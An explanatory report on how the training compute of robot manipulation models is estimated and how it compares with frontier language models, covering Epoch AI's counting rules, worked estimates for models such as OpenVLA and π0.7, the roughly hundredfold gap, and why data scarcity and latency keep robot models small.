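# Training compute of robot models compared with frontier language models

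## How is the training compute of a robot model counted?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip. Researchers use training compute to measure the size of a training effort, partly because benchmark scores within a family of language models rise fairly predictably with it.

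A robot model is a neural network that chooses a robot's actions, such as where to move an arm and when to close its gripper. Much of the recent work is on manipulation, which means grasping, moving and assembling objects with a robot arm or hand. Robot models train with far less compute than frontier models, which are the general-purpose AI models with the most training compute at a given date. In recent years nearly all frontier models have been language models. In August 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI put the gap between robot models and frontier models at about 100 times. The size of the gap depends on whether the count includes the training of the language or vision model that most robot models now start from. Including it can raise the count for a single robot model about tenfold.

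### Two ways to estimate training compute

When developers do not publish a figure, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of AI models, describes two main methods. The first counts operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a network. Tokens are the small pieces of data it receives, such as word fragments or image patches. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The network performs about two operations to produce an output, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more in a backward pass that works out how each parameter should change. If developers run through the same data several times, every pass (called an epoch) counts. In models that activate only some of their parameters for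 each token, only the active ones count. The formula suits transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models. Convolutional image networks reuse the same parameters at many positions in a picture, so their operations have to be counted layer by layer.

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the theoretical peak speed that the chips reach in practice. In large training runs it is typically between 30% and 50%, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. Epoch's example is ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 whose training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one V100 chip. At a peak of 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

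Epoch AI prefers the first method where it has enough information, because utilisation is usually a guess. It labels its estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning they could be off by a factor of about 3, 10 or 31 respectively, in either direction. Robotics papers often lack the details needed for even a speculative estimate. Epoch AI could not clearly reach that level for most of the robotics works it looked at, and it left many out, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics. Its comparison uses the 26 manipulation models that remained.

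### From robot data to pretrained backbones

Two Google systems released within a year of each other show why the count became complicated. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) presented *RT-1*, a network of 35 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models. Over 17 months, they collected about 130,000 demonstrations by having people steer 13 robots with virtual-reality remotes through tasks such as "place water bottle upright". RT-1 takes the six latest camera images and a written instruction, compresses them into 48 tokens, and outputs a movement three times a second. The researchers divided each dimension of movement into 256 steps, so the network picks an action much as a language model picks its next word.

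RT-1 learned its robot skills from demonstrations, but two small components were pretrained. Its image network had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and a separate network turned the instructions into numbers. People often describe RT-1 as a model trained on robot data alone, which is nearly right. *Recurrent-Depth VLA* (Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues, 2026), for example, groups it with the models "trained from scratch for robotic tasks", which the paper says struggled with new environments, tasks and objects.

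*RT-2* (2023) describes the opposite approach. Its largest version has 55 billion parameters, about 1,600 times as many as RT-1, and nearly all of what they encode comes from the web. The Google DeepMind researchers started with an existing vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about a picture. They trained it to express what the robot should do as a string of whole numbers, which software converts into a shift and a rotation of the gripper. They added no parameters, and their robot data resembled RT-1's.

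A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot model that turns camera images and an instruction into actions. It is built on a pretrained model, called its backbone. Its training compute therefore has two parts. Inherited compute is used to train the backbone before any robot training, and robot-specific compute is used to train the model for robot control.

Pretraining has since become the norm. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks starts from a pretrained model. Several, including Physical Intelligence and Figure, build on VLMs. The company 1X derives actions from a video-generating model, Skild AI pretrains on very large simulations, and Generalist AI pretrains on recordings of real robots.

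### Epoch AI's counting rule

In all of these cases, Epoch AI counts all the compute ever used to train the parameters that affect the robot's actions, regardless of who trained them or why. By this rule, RT-2's training compute is 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP. This total includes the training of its backbone, PaLI-X-55B, which in turn includes the training of the two models that make up most of PaLI-X: the image network ViT-22B and the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model UL2.

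The rule's effect is most striking for PaLM-SayCan, a 2022 Google system in which a large language model, PaLM, chooses the robot's next skill and other networks carry out the movements. Google did not retrain PaLM for the robot, but PaLM's choices affect what the robot does, so Epoch assigns PaLM-SayCan the same training compute as PaLM itself, 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than four times RT-2's figure, and Epoch calls PaLM-SayCan a major outlier.

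RT-1 is not among the 26 models, but its training compute can be roughly estimated from the design that Brohan and colleagues describe. Its transformer has 19 million parameters and processes 48 tokens per decision, which by the first formula makes about 5.5 × 10⁹ FLOP for each training example. The convolutional image network, EfficientNet-B3, needs about 3.6 × 10⁹ FLOP to process one image, or 6.5 × 10¹⁰ for six images with the backward pass included. If a demonstration lasts ten seconds, or 30 decisions, then 130,000 demonstrations yield about 4 million examples, and one pass over them takes 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Assuming between 10 and 100 passes, training would take 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The image network's earlier training on ImageNet would add a similar amount. RT-1 therefore probably took something like 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than the total for RT-2. PerAct, a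 small robot model from about the same time that Epoch did plot, comes to 8.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

### A worked example: OpenVLA

OpenVLA is a good model for trying the rule because its developers, from Stanford, Berkeley and several other institutions, published most of the necessary details. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a VLA with three parts. A visual encoder with 600 million parameters turns the camera image into numerical patches, a small projector converts these into a form the language model can process, and the language model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, produces the action. The developers replaced the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary with action tokens and trained the whole network on 970,000 robot demonstrations.

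The first formula applies to the inherited part. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. The hardware method is easier for the robot-specific part. The final training run used 64 A100 chips for 14 days, or 21,500 chip-hours. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second at the precision common in such training, and 40% is a reasonable guess at utilisation.

| Part | Calculation | FLOP |
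|---|---|---|
| Inherited: Llama 2 7B | 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Robot-specific training | 21,500 hours × 3,600 seconds × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 | about 1 × 10²² |
| Sum of the two | | 9.4 × 10²² |
| Epoch AI's total | | 1.1 × 10²³ |

The sum is about 15% below Epoch's figure, which is very close for estimates of this kind. Epoch does not itemise its total, but the visual encoder probably explains most of the difference, since it combines two networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, that each had long pretraining. Utilisation does not explain it, because any value between 30% and 50% puts the robot-specific part between 0.7 and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

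Robot training therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the compute behind OpenVLA. That share overstates how much new data the model saw, because the developers made 27 passes through their dataset, whereas language models usually make one or two. They found that performance on real robots kept improving with the repetition. Using input images of 384 by 384 pixels, instead of the final model's 224 by 224, tripled training time and brought no measurable benefit.

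### What the count leaves out

Epoch AI excludes the compute that developers use to run simulations or generate training data. It does the same for frontier models, so the comparison is consistent, but in robotics the excluded compute can exceed the compute it counts. NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1 has a total of 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Part of its training data came from NVIDIA's Cosmos world models, which generate video of how a scene might unfold. The largest Cosmos model took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about 20 times GR00T N1's total, and that total includes none of it.

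A smaller Cosmos model does appear in Epoch's data, at 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because researchers fine-tuned it to control a robot directly. Epoch therefore counts all of such a model's training compute if its parameters end up inside the robot's controller, but none if the model only produces videos from which the controller learns. This rule is easy to apply, but the totals for developers who rely heavily on simulation or synthetic data, such as Skild AI, will understate the compute that went into the robot.

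### Should inherited compute count?

Epoch includes inherited compute because it affects what the robot can do, for example by improving perception or planning. The experiments in *OpenVLA* support this, suggesting that much of the model's ability comes from its backbone, whose training compute would otherwise be left out of the count. On tasks where the robot had to pick out the object named in the instruction, using LLaVA as the backbone VLM beat using IDEFICS-1 by 35 percentage points. In tests on new robot set-ups, the finished model also beat Diffusion Policy, a method that learns from robot demonstrations without a pretrained backbone, by 20.4%.

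A second reason to include pretraining is consistency with how other models are counted. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch's figures, defines training compute as pretraining plus fine-tuning. A chatbot's total therefore includes its pretraining, even if only the last stage taught it to chat.

The case against including the backbone's training compute is that the total then indicates little about how much the model was trained on robot control. Physical Intelligence released π0 in October 2024 and its successor π0.5 in April 2025, and Epoch AI lists both at 6.1 × 10²² FLOP. The most likely reason is that the backbone makes up nearly all of both totals, so any robot training the company added is too small to change the rounded figure. A robotics group can also multiply its model's total by switching to a larger backbone, without collecting any more demonstrations.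 A higher total also doesn't mean that a robot model is more capable. Across 29 tasks, the success rate of OpenVLA, at 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, was 16.5 percentage points higher than that of Google DeepMind's RT-2-X, at 6.0 × 10²³ FLOP.

The rule also becomes awkward when a robot uses a frontier model while it works. Rivière and Denain report that Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for tasks such as deciding what to do and tracking progress through a plan. Applied strictly, the rule would count all the compute used to train those models as the robot's, which would close much of the gap with frontier models without any additional robot training.

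The inclusive total measures the computation used to produce the network that controls the robot, while the robot-specific figure measures how far developers have scaled up training for control itself. The robot-specific figure is much harder to find. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately for only 260 of the 3,731 models in its general database, and it based its view of robot-specific compute on 10 of the 26 manipulation models. The largest robot-specific figure among those ten was about 10²³ FLOP, for GR00T N1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model with an inclusive total of 5.8 × 10²³.

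## How far behind frontier models are robot models, and is the gap closing?

In August 2025 robot models were roughly three years behind frontier models in training compute. Epoch AI's fitted trend lines show the gap widening slowly, from about 44-fold at the start of 2018 to about 96-fold in August 2025, but the robot data are too sparse to rule out a stable or even narrowing gap. Evidence from 2026 is sparser still, but it doesn't suggest that robot models are catching up.

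### How Epoch AI measured the gap

Epoch AI gathered robotics papers from public reading lists, its own database and two experts' suggestions. The 26 models in its comparison all come from papers that tested a robot on a real-world manipulation task. Epoch fitted its trend to only the 14 leading models, those that were among the five largest in the dataset when they came out.

The comparison series applies the same top-five rule to AI models of every kind. In 2018 and 2019, it includes the image generator BigGAN and two game-playing systems, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five. From 2020 on, it consists almost entirely of language models.

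For each series, Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × time in years

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means compute grows by the same factor each year, 10ᵇ, where b is the line's slope. The published trend values imply that b is about 0.65 for robot models and 0.69 for frontier models, so compute grows about 4.5 and 5 times a year, respectively. Epoch estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew random samples from the data points, in which a point could appear several times or not at all, and refitted the line to each sample. The 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the results.

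| | January 2018 | August 2025 | 90% interval, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot models (FLOP) | 2.7 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 × 10²³ to 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Frontier models (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Gap | 44 times | 96 times | |

Robot models trailed frontier models by just under three years in August 2025, when the robot line reached 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a level the frontier line had passed in September 2022. The lag was a little shorter in July 2020, when the robot line reached the frontier's level from two and a half years earlier, in January 2018. At these growth rates, the gap in compute widens by about 11% a year and doubles roughly every seven years.

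Comparing individual models gives a rougher picture. Training RT-2 (July 2023) took 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and training OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10²⁵, or 37 times as much. Two years later, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, barely more than RT-2, while xAI's Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶, which is 24 times as much as GPT-4 and about 860 times as much as GR00T N1.5. This last comparison exaggerates the gap, because Grok 4 lies above the frontier line and GR00T N1.5 lies below the robot line. Grok 4 took about 360 times as much compute as the Cosmos model that researchers fine-tuned for robot control (1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

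### Is the gap really widening?

The difference between growth of 4.5 and 5 times a year is small compared with the uncertainty in the robot trend. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the robot trend line in January 2018 runs from 2.2 × 10¹⁸ to 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a factor of 160. A line from the top of that interval to the bottom of the August 2025 interval implies growth of 2.7 times a year, and a line from the bottom to the top implies 7.7 times a year. The same calculation for frontier models gives only 4.4 to 5.5 times a year. Robot compute could therefore have grown considerably more slowly than frontier compute, or somewhat faster.

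The interval is wide partly because there are few early robot models. Only three in the dataset predate CLIPort, which appeared in September 2021. CLIPort used 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than any of those three, but it still entered the top five because it was only the fourth model. Refitting the line without CLIPort lowers the growth rate to about 4.0 times a year and shrinks the gap in August 2025 to 77 times.

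Two Google systems from 2022 have a larger effect in the other direction. PaLM-SayCan and the similar Inner Monologue each inherit PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the highest value in the whole robot series. Without them, the remaining 12 points still give growth of about 4.4 times a year, but the line reaches only 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP in August 2025, and the gap is 230 times. (The same method applied to all 14 points gives 2.1 × 10²⁴, close to the published 2.3 × 10²⁴, so the refit is a fair test.)

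These two systems also don't fit neatly into a steady trend. In mid-2022 the largest robot systems used about as much training compute as the largest AI model in the data, Google's Minerva, at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the gap is measured as the ratio between the record holders, there was almost no gap. Over the next three years no robot model in the dataset exceeded PaLM-SayCan's compute, while the frontier record rose about 185-fold. The fitted robot line rose almost 90-fold in the same period because it tracks the leading group of models rather than the record.

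The comparison also depends on small choices about which models to include. Epoch AI took one model from each paper, the one that seemed most generally capable in real-world tests. For Google's PaLM-E, it used the 12-billion-parameter version, at 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest PaLM-E had 562 billion parameters and incorporated the full PaLM, so including it would have added a third point at the top of the chart.

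### How firm is the factor of 100?

Epoch published the first row of the table below. The others are recalculations from its data.

| Method | Gap in August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Trend lines, all 14 leading robot models | 96 times |
| Trend lines without CLIPort | 77 times |
| Trend lines without the two PaLM systems | 230 times |
| Trend lines without any of these three | 160 times |
| Largest frontier model against largest robot system | 200 times |
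| Same, without the two PaLM systems | 360 times |
| Frontier trend against largest robot-specific training | about 2,200 times |

The last row counts only robot-specific compute, using the figure for GR00T N1.5. The other rows include inherited compute.

The gap itself has no published interval, but dividing the outer ends of the two 90% intervals gives a range of 13 to 540 times. That range is too wide, because reaching either end would require both lines to be wrong in opposite directions. If their errors are independent, combining them as the square root of the sum of squares on a logarithmic scale gives roughly 18 to 400 times. "About 100 times" is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate.

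Bootstrapping cannot account for the uncertainty from models missing from the dataset. The most important missing model is probably Gemini Robotics, which Google DeepMind built on Gemini 2.0. If its backbone took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, Gemini Robotics would have used four times as much compute as the next largest model in the robot series, and Grok 4 only 50 times as much as Gemini Robotics. Epoch AI searched papers and industry news up to July 2025 and found no convincing evidence of robot training runs larger than those it lists.

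The frontier figures are uncertain as well. The robot comparison puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵, less than a third as much. When a developer discloses too little for a direct estimate, Epoch may infer compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute is known, reads off the compute that matches the new model's score, and takes the median over several benchmarks. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4.6 times the true figure of 1.0 × 10²⁴. The method tends to overestimate compute for developers that train more efficiently, because they get higher scores from the same compute.

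### What has changed by December 2026?

If both trends had continued, robot models would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, and frontier models would have reached about 1.9 × 10²⁷, or about 110 times as much. The evidence for both figures is weak.

Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. But it also still lists Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. Larger runs may well exist, since most developers keep their training compute secret.

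Anthropic broke with that secrecy on December 4, 2026, when its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities. Outside estimates had typically been too high. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported a clarification from Anthropic that the total includes reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which a model learns from rewards.

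The statement covers only "most" models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the same discussion that Anthropic's largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies may also use more compute. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company cannot see its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

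The disclosure hardly affects the August 2025 estimate. Only three Claude models appear in that frontier series, all from 2023 and 2024 and all below the fitted line. Its main effect is on the comparison for 2026, which now depends on what "frontier" means:

| Frontier model in the comparison | Training compute (FLOP) | Ratio to the Cosmos robot model (1.4 × 10²⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Most Claude models of 2026 | less than 10²⁶ | less than about 70 times |
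| Grok 4, the largest known run | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | about 360 times |
| Frontier trend extended to December 2026 | 1.9 × 10²⁷ | about 1,400 times |

The last row is the least plausible, because it extends the frontier trend by 16 months but leaves robot models at their 2025 level. The first row is more useful for estimating how much compute a highly capable model needs, because the model that used the most compute is not necessarily the most capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than contemporaries such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, despite pretraining on more data than any model before it.

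There is no 2026 equivalent of Epoch's dataset for robot models, but rough estimates are possible for two of them. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest model in Physical Intelligence's series, a 5-billion-parameter VLA whose backbone is the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. Google trained that version on about 4 trillion tokens, so the VLA inherits about 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²), or 1 × 10²³ FLOP, of training compute.

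That figure leaves out a second network. While the robot works, an image model can draw what the scene should look like after the next step, and π0.7 uses the picture as a goal. Because the picture affects the robot's actions, the image model counts toward the total under Epoch's rule. Physical Intelligence built the image model from BAGEL, which started from a 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model that Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens. Training that language model alone took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total for π0.7 is therefore about 10²³ FLOP or at least 9 × 10²³ FLOP, depending on whether the robot uses the image model.

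*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VLA, a robot model trained on about 20,000 hours of recordings from two-armed robots. It uses Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL as its backbone. The smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 trillion text and image tokens, so LingBot-VLA builds on at least 4 × 10²³ FLOP of earlier training.

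The robot-specific part is probably much smaller. The developers' software processes 261 training samples a second on eight GPUs. If every second of recording yields 30 samples, one pass through the data takes about 18,400 GPU-hours. At 40% utilisation, that is about 0.8 × 10²² FLOP on A100 chips or 2.6 × 10²² on the faster H100s. Matching the robot-specific training of GR00T N1.5 would take at least four passes.

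Both models fall well short of the 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP projected for December 2026 by extending the robot trend. These are only two models, and other developers may have trained larger ones. Still, the estimates are consistent with the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026), which observes that robotics groups mostly use small VLMs because these already handle the language and image tasks that robots need them for. As long as that holds, a larger frontier model does not automatically increase the compute that the next robot model inherits.

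### How long would it take to catch up?

At the fitted growth rates robot models never catch up, because the frontier grows slightly faster. Catching up requires the frontier to slow down or robotics to speed up, and the time needed depends on the ratio of the two growth rates:

years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(robot growth ÷ frontier growth)

If frontier compute had stopped growing in August 2025 while robot compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, robot models would close the 96-fold gap in about three years, in the second half of 2028. Leaving out the PaLM systems widens the gap to 230-fold, which would take a little under four years to close.

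If frontier compute instead kept growing fivefold a year and robot compute grew tenfold, the gap would halve every year and close after about six and a half years. If the gap started at 230 times, closing it would take nearly eight. Both fields would by then be training models with about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 18,000 times as much as Grok 4. Such a run is hard to imagine within that time, so a robotics boom alone is unlikely to close the gap. Slower growth in frontier compute would make much more difference.

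The gap could also close in a single step, as it did in 2022, if developers use frontier models to control robots, as several groups did in 2026. Robot-specific compute cannot jump this way. Even if frontier compute stayed at its August 2025 level, robot-specific compute would have to grow about 2,200-fold to catch up, which would take just over five years at 4.5 times a year.

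## Why do robot models use so little compute, and would more help?

Robot models use little compute mainly because there is too little robot data to train on. Robots also need to respond quickly, which favours small models. Experiments suggest that more compute helps when developers also add data or use larger models, while longer training on a small dataset can make a model worse. Researchers disagree about whether a much larger backbone would help on its own.

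### Is access to compute the limit?

Many of the strongest manipulation models come from labs that train far larger models for other purposes, so Epoch AI thinks a lack of access to compute probably isn't what keeps robot models small. For example, training Meta's language model Llama 4 Behemoth, from April 2025, took 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2,300 times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model Meta released two months later. Epoch concludes that the labs cannot yet use more compute effectively in robotics, and suggests scarce data and hardware constraints as possible reasons.

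Start-ups are a harder test of this argument, since they may lack the money for more compute. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (6.1 × 10²² FLOP) and Figure's Helix (8.8 × 10²²) used much less compute than NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 (5.8 × 10²³). But both used more than V-JEPA 2-AC, and more than ten times as much as Google DeepMind's ALOHA Unleashed (3.6 × 10²¹), so the richest developers don't always use the most compute for robot models.

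A well-funded start-up could afford a training run dozens of times larger than π0.5's, but not a frontier-scale one. If an H100 chip costs $3 an hour and runs at 40% utilisation, all of π0.5's training compute would cost about $130,000, including the inherited part that Physical Intelligence did not have to pay for. Matching the robot trend line of August 2025 would cost about $5 million, and matching the frontier line about $460 million. The start-up Rhoda AI raised $450 million in March 2026, according to The Robot Report.

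Access to compute still matters for experiments, because developers train many trial versions for each model they release. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports using only about 20,000 of more than 100,000 available hours of recordings in its scaling experiments because of a limited compute budget.

### How much compute can robot data absorb?

The full Xiaomi dataset shows how little computation even a large collection of recordings requires. The largest version of the model has 10.5 billion parameters. Assuming 10 frames a second and 256 tokens a frame, one pass through the data takes:

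100,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 frames × 256 tokens ≈ 9.2 × 10¹¹ tokens

6 × (1.05 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × (9.2 × 10¹¹ tokens) ≈ 5.8 × 10²² FLOP

That is about 3,800 times below the frontier trend of August 2025. Three cameras recording 30 frames a second would raise the figure ninefold, to about 420 times below the trend. The token count is a twentieth of the 18 trillion used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and it overstates the amount of new information because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical.

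Robot data traditionally comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task. Sartor and Thompson (2024) point out in *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* that the supply grows only in proportion to the hours people work, and that no robot can produce more than 24 hours of data a day. The 20,000 hours of data used to train LingBot-VLA would take one operator about ten years of full-time work to record. Teleoperated recordings also tend to repeat a narrow range of tasks in a few places.

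Handheld devices let people record training data without a robot. A person does ordinary tasks with a handheld gripper fitted with a camera, so recording can take place in homes, shops and factories. Xiaomi collected its 100,000 hours this way, and a VLM described what happens in every clip in about two weeks. Xiaomi then used another 10,000 hours, mostly recorded on robots, to teach its model to move real robots.

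The start-up Generalist has collected even more. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) describes 270,000 hours of recordings, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. By the time of its next model, GEN-1, the company said it had collected over half a million hours, according to the news report *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Much of this comes from "data hands", wearable pincers that record a worker's small movements along with video.

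Ordinary video of people is far more plentiful than robot data, but it doesn't include the commands a robot would need to do the same thing. Physical Intelligence found that its models learned to transfer skills from human video to robots only as their robot training data became larger and more diverse. Human video may therefore add to robot data without replacing it. The company Dyna tested between 1,000 and 1 million hours of human video, and the benefit had not levelled off at 1 million hours, according to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* in the newsletter topicqueue.

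The table applies the same assumptions to four of these collections. It uses a 10.5-billion-parameter model for each, so the figures show how much compute could be used to train on the data. They are not estimates of the actual models' training compute.

| Data | Hours | One pass (FLOP) | Distance below frontier trend, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA, teleoperation | 20,000 | 1.2 × 10²² | 19,000 times |
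| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, handheld devices | 100,000 | 5.8 × 10²² | 3,800 times |
| GEN-0, devices and robots | 270,000 | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1,400 times |
| Dyna, human video | 1,000,000 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 380 times |

Generalist does not have enough data to occupy a frontier-scale computing cluster for long. The company's training system can process 6.85 years of recordings a day, so one pass through all 270,000 hours takes four and a half days. Generalist declared in 2025 that data no longer limited robotics, which may be true of its own experiments.

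A 10.5-billion-parameter model would need about 380 million hours of recordings to reach the frontier trend in training compute with one pass over the data. Collecting them at 10,000 hours a week would take more than 700 years. A model 100 times larger would need only 3.8 million hours, but the robot would depend on a model with a trillion parameters.

### Why do robots favour small models?

A chatbot can take several seconds to answer, but a robot arm may need a new command every few hundredths of a second. The 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2, which ran on a cloud service, could make only one to three decisions a second, while a 5-billion-parameter version made about five. Amelia Michael notes in an August 2026 essay that the controllers that keep humanoid robots upright send commands to the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second.

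Developers have therefore chosen small backbones, such as the 3-billion-parameter VLM in π0 and the 7-billion-parameter one in Helix. Helix's VLM runs only seven to nine times a second, which is too slow to control a humanoid directly, so Figure paired it with an 80-million-parameter network that issues commands 200 times a second. Small backbones also generally took less compute to pretrain, which reduces the compute a robot model inherits.

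The speed limit has become less strict since RT-2. Many newer models predict a series of movements at once, called an action chunk, and the robot can carry out one chunk while the model computes the next. LingBot-VLA predicts 50 steps at a time. But later movements in a chunk rely on older camera images, so the robot reacts more slowly to surprises.

Large models can also save time by activating only some of their parameters for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) used such a model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, as the backbone of a VLA. The model has 552 billion parameters, yet the whole system took a median of 216 milliseconds per action chunk, compared with 115 for a version with a 2-billion-parameter backbone. The system also saves time by running only the first half of the model's layers and not writing out any reasoning. But it needs four H200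 data-centre chips, compared with one for the smaller version, so the larger system is impractical to carry on a robot.

The need for a robot to react quickly limits the size of its model more than the length of its training. Developers could train a small model for much longer without slowing the robot down, if they had enough data to make the extra training worthwhile.

### What happens when developers scale up?

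Researchers summarise the effect of scale with scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's error or success to its size, data or training compute. Sartor and Thompson looked for such relationships in 327 papers on robot models and on language models used in robotics. Only 13% of the papers included any test of scale. For tests with at least three data points, they fitted a power law, which for data has this form:

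error rate = (A ÷ D)ᵅ + E

Here the error rate is the share of failed attempts, D is the amount of data, and A, α and E are fitted constants. A larger α means faster improvement. The median α was 0.217 for data, 0.172 for model size and 0.105 for compute. At these medians, and ignoring E, halving the error rate would take 24 times as much data, 56 times as many parameters or 736 times as much compute.

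The compute figure is the least well supported of the three, because all the compute tests came from a single paper whose largest training run used 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 9,000 times less than the robot-specific training of GR00T N1.5. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Based on the median exponents, halving the error rate takes about six times as much data on tasks like those in training, but about 460 times as much on unfamiliar ones. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* also found power laws in imitation learning, where a model learns to copy recorded behaviour, but the exponents depended heavily on the experimental set-up.

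More recent experiments are much larger and use two measures. Prediction error is the difference between the movements a model predicts and those in recordings it has not seen. Success rate is the share of attempts in which a robot completes its task. Prediction error is much easier to measure, but a robot can follow a recording closely and still fail at the one moment that requires precision.

Guo and colleagues trained the 5-billion-parameter version of Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on 2,500, 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of recordings. On the two smaller datasets, prediction error fell and then rose as training continued, a sign that the model was memorising its data. On the two larger datasets, it kept falling. This is direct evidence that the amount of data limits how much compute helps, because additional compute eventually made the model's predictions worse on the smaller datasets.

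The researchers then gave every version the same further training and tested it on four household tasks, such as storing shoes and packing a bag, in places it had not seen. The success rate rose from 26% without training on the recordings to 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with 20,000. The last doubling of the data still added 6 percentage points.

They also compared three model sizes, each trained on 20,000 hours. Prediction error fell less with size than it had with data, so they called data the main bottleneck. The robot tests support that conclusion less clearly. The success rate rose from 61% with 2.6 billion parameters to 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion. Quadrupling the model's size added 18 points, compared with the 22 points gained from eight times as much data.

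Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit from data when they increased LingBot-VLA's training set from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Average success on 25 real-world tasks rose with no sign of levelling off. But the finished model was still far from reliable. It succeeded in only 17% of attempts on the full set of 100 tasks, even after training on 130 demonstrations of each task.

GEN-0 extends the range to 270,000 hours of data, though only its developer, Generalist, has reported the results. Generalist says that the prediction error of its 1-billion-parameter models soon stopped falling, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters continued to benefit from further training. Together with the Xiaomi results, this suggests that larger models become more useful as the dataset grows, as happened with language models.

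Generalist also found that prediction error on new tasks fell as a power law as it added pretraining data. In blind comparisons on real robots, models with more pretraining data succeeded more often after only 5.6 hours of task-specific training. The best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task-specific data, so large-scale pretraining had not removed the need for task-specific data.

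By training on video, developers can use more compute without waiting for more robot recordings. Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026) treats robot control as video generation. The model predicts how the scene will look, converts the predicted video into movements and checks the result through the robot's cameras, repeating this every few hundred milliseconds. According to the podcast RoboPapers, the company pretrains the model on hundreds of years of video and can then teach it a new task with as little as 20 hours of robot data. The Robot Report cites a company figure of ten hours for some tasks.

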